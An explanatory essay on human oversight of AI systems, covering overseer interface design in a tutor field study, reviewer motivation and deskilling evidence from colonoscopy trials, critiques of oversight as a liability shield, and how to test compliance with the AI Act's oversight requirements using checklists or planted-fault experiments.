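Two groups left out the "accept" button because a button beside each answer would lead overseers to think each one needs a decision, drawing them back into grading. But without the button, nobody can tell an answer the overseer checked from one they never read. The interface could solve this by logging which answers the overseer opened.

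Features that shape the overseer's relationship to the AI need more caution. One group added a chatbot with a human name, and another added a penguin that danced at good answers. Faas and colleagues accept that such features might make the work more pleasant but warn that they could also bias the overseer.

The study describes what participants experienced and wanted but does not report how many grading errors they caught. They spent only 20 minutes on the task and drew their interfaces on paper, so the twelve considerations still need to be tested to see whether they improve error detection.

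### Six changes to a working interface

Faas and colleagues tested some of these ideas in the 2026 field study of the statistics tutors. They observed twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. They introduced six changes in week 9.

| Change | What it added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation filter** | Choosing conversations by criteria such as length | Tutors valued the control and found the work more stimulating |
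| **Peer sharing** | Posting a conversation with a comment for other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| **Feedback inbox** | Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Tutors valued it but wanted it more often |
| **Save for later** | Setting a conversation aside | Less useful than expected, though one tutor used it to discuss cases with colleagues |
| **Student messaging** | Writing to a student without knowing their name | Allowed more direct corrections, but students could not reply |
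| **Change in the assistant's behaviour** | New instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback | Made the purpose of the work clearer, but happened only once |

Seven of the eight tutors rated mastery higher afterwards, and the eighth gave the same rating as before. The other results were less clear. Tutors praised peer sharing in the workshop, but all except one rated the task as sociable as before or less so. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing may have made them more aware of what was missing. The work remained repetitive, and tutors still did not know whether their feedback made a difference.

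The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One noticed having treated something as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another. The tutors asked for guidance that would put everyone "on the same page". An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but the teaching team has to decide how the assistant should behave. Until the team defines what counts as a fault, nobody can calculate a detection rate for such cases.

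The evidence is limited. Eight tutors from one course used the new interface for only about three weeks. All six changes were introduced at once and there was no comparison group, so their effects are hard to separate from each other or from the pressure of approaching exams. The researchers asked the tutors how they experienced the work but did not measure how many bad answers the tutors found.

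This last gap matters most for the filter, which was one of the two most popular changes. If tutors use it to pick the most interesting conversations, wrong answers in dull ones may go unread, so a feature that improves motivation could lower the number of faults found. Researchers could test this by planting equal numbers of faults in conversations that tutors tend to choose and in those they tend to skip.

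### Motivation and skill over time

A test in the first week measures overseers at their best. The tutors called the work "boring" and "tiring", and one said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They mentioned it less in their weekly meetings as the course went on. Their workload was manageable, so a workload questionnaire alone would not have revealed the problem. People also lose vigilance within one long session. The shop should therefore repeat its test after three months and after a year, include faults late in a shift, and ask reviewers whether they think their work has any effect.

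Planted faults could even motivate reviewers by showing them that someone notices what they catch, but they would not replace real effects, such as seeing a reported error corrected.

People who rely on a system may lose skill even if they stay motivated, because they get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The share in which the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered 1,443 procedures, and the 95%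 confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain part of the fall.

A later trial in Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. After it was removed, they did no better or worse than at the start, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

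The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian trial's confidence interval includes a fall to about 23% among experienced doctors, which would be almost as large as the fall in Poland. The studies also measured slightly different things, and three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible but unproven risk, at least over a few months.

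An organisation can check whether overseers have become worse at judging cases on their own by having them do some without the system and comparing the results with those from before it was introduced. In the refund shop, each reviewer could decide a few complaints a week from the original documents alone. This would also help keep their judgment independent. Faas and colleagues see that independence as at risk when overseers learn from the system, as several of the tutors did.

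### Oversight as an excuse

Some critics think that requiring human oversight does more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines laws that let governments use algorithms if a person has some oversight of the final decision. These laws assume that the person protects the public from the algorithm's faults. If people cannot oversee algorithms as intended, the requirement makes matters worse because it reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without correcting its faults. For example, a public authority might answer criticism of a biased benefits system by pointing out that an official signs every decision.

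*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several well-known accidents with automated systems, along with the media coverage, and finds that people may assign responsibility to someone who had little control over what happened. While a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by the ethnography organisation EPIC.

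Together, these arguments imply that everyone else involved has a reason to keep a weak overseer in place, because the overseer's presence justifies using the system and the overseer takes the blame when it fails.

There is evidence that people can oversee automation well under the right conditions. Licensed nuclear operators did so with better displays in two of Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments. But those operators were highly trained, and the displays in the third experiment did not help them. A benefits official with 200 cases a day may not do as well.

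An imperfect overseer may still prevent some harm in a system that would be in use anyway. But Green argues that the promise of oversight may be what makes the system acceptable in the first place. If so, a fair evaluation would compare the system and its overseer with what the authority would otherwise do, such as having officials decide without an algorithm. Testing the system only with and without its overseer leaves out that alternative.

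The most convincing response is to require proof before deployment. An authority that relies on human oversight to justify a system would have to show, with the actual interface and ordinary staff, that overseers catch enough of the system's faults. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) cites Green on this kind of empirical demonstration. If the overseers fail the test, the authority would have to change the interface, restrict the system or not use it. The test would still need repeating, because testing fresh and attentive staff doesn't show how they will perform a year later.

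Test results would also help with the problem Elish describes. If the shop knows that its reviewers catch 70% of planted faults, it can expect them to miss three in ten real errors. One missed refund is then hardly proof of negligence, and the managers who accepted that rate share responsibility for the miss.

### Why legal compliance is hard to test

The AI Act requires effective oversight but does not specify how an inspector should recognise it. Langer and colleagues describe two approaches. An inspector could use a checklist to check, for example, whether a stop button exists and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. Or researchers could observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad outputs.

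A checklist takes few resources, but inspectors can complete it without anyone catching a fault. They can also keep adding items indefinitely, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum shift length. Sterz and colleagues connect the Act's requirements on overriding and stopping a system with both causal power and self-control. Inspectors can use a checklist to confirm that the stop button works, but they can't use it to establish that a tired employee will press it.

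Experiments measure whether an interface makes oversight work, but they need time and specialists, and their results may not apply elsewhere. An explanation that helps radiologists may not help loan officers. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test. Langer and colleagues mention software updates and staff changes as possible reasons to retest, and in many organisations one or the other happens every month.

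Some requirements are hard to test with either approach because there is no agreed right answer. Fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so two inspectors could disagree about whether an overseer was right to override a decision. Other requirements concern states of mind. Under the Act, overseers should "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system, but a person who can describe automation bias accurately in an interview may still accept a wrong output soon afterwards.

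Without clear standards, companies cannot be sure whether they comply, so small businesses without a compliance department may avoid useful systems. Almost any arrangement could also count as compliant, and a company can later defend whatever it did as the best possible option.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. This is sensible, but a checklist that shows no problems is not good evidence that overseers catch faults. It would be safer to require at least a small planted-fault test wherever a system's approval depends on human oversight. For the refund shop, 500 cases and 17 hours of work are feasible. For a rare medical emergency, collecting 100 realistic faults could take years, and several hospitals would probably have to share them.

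Even a good test doesn't determine what result is good enough. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, a legal working group concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment. A catch rate of 70% may be acceptable for refunds but far too low for insulin doses. Whoever is responsible should set the threshold before the test, so that the results can't influence it.
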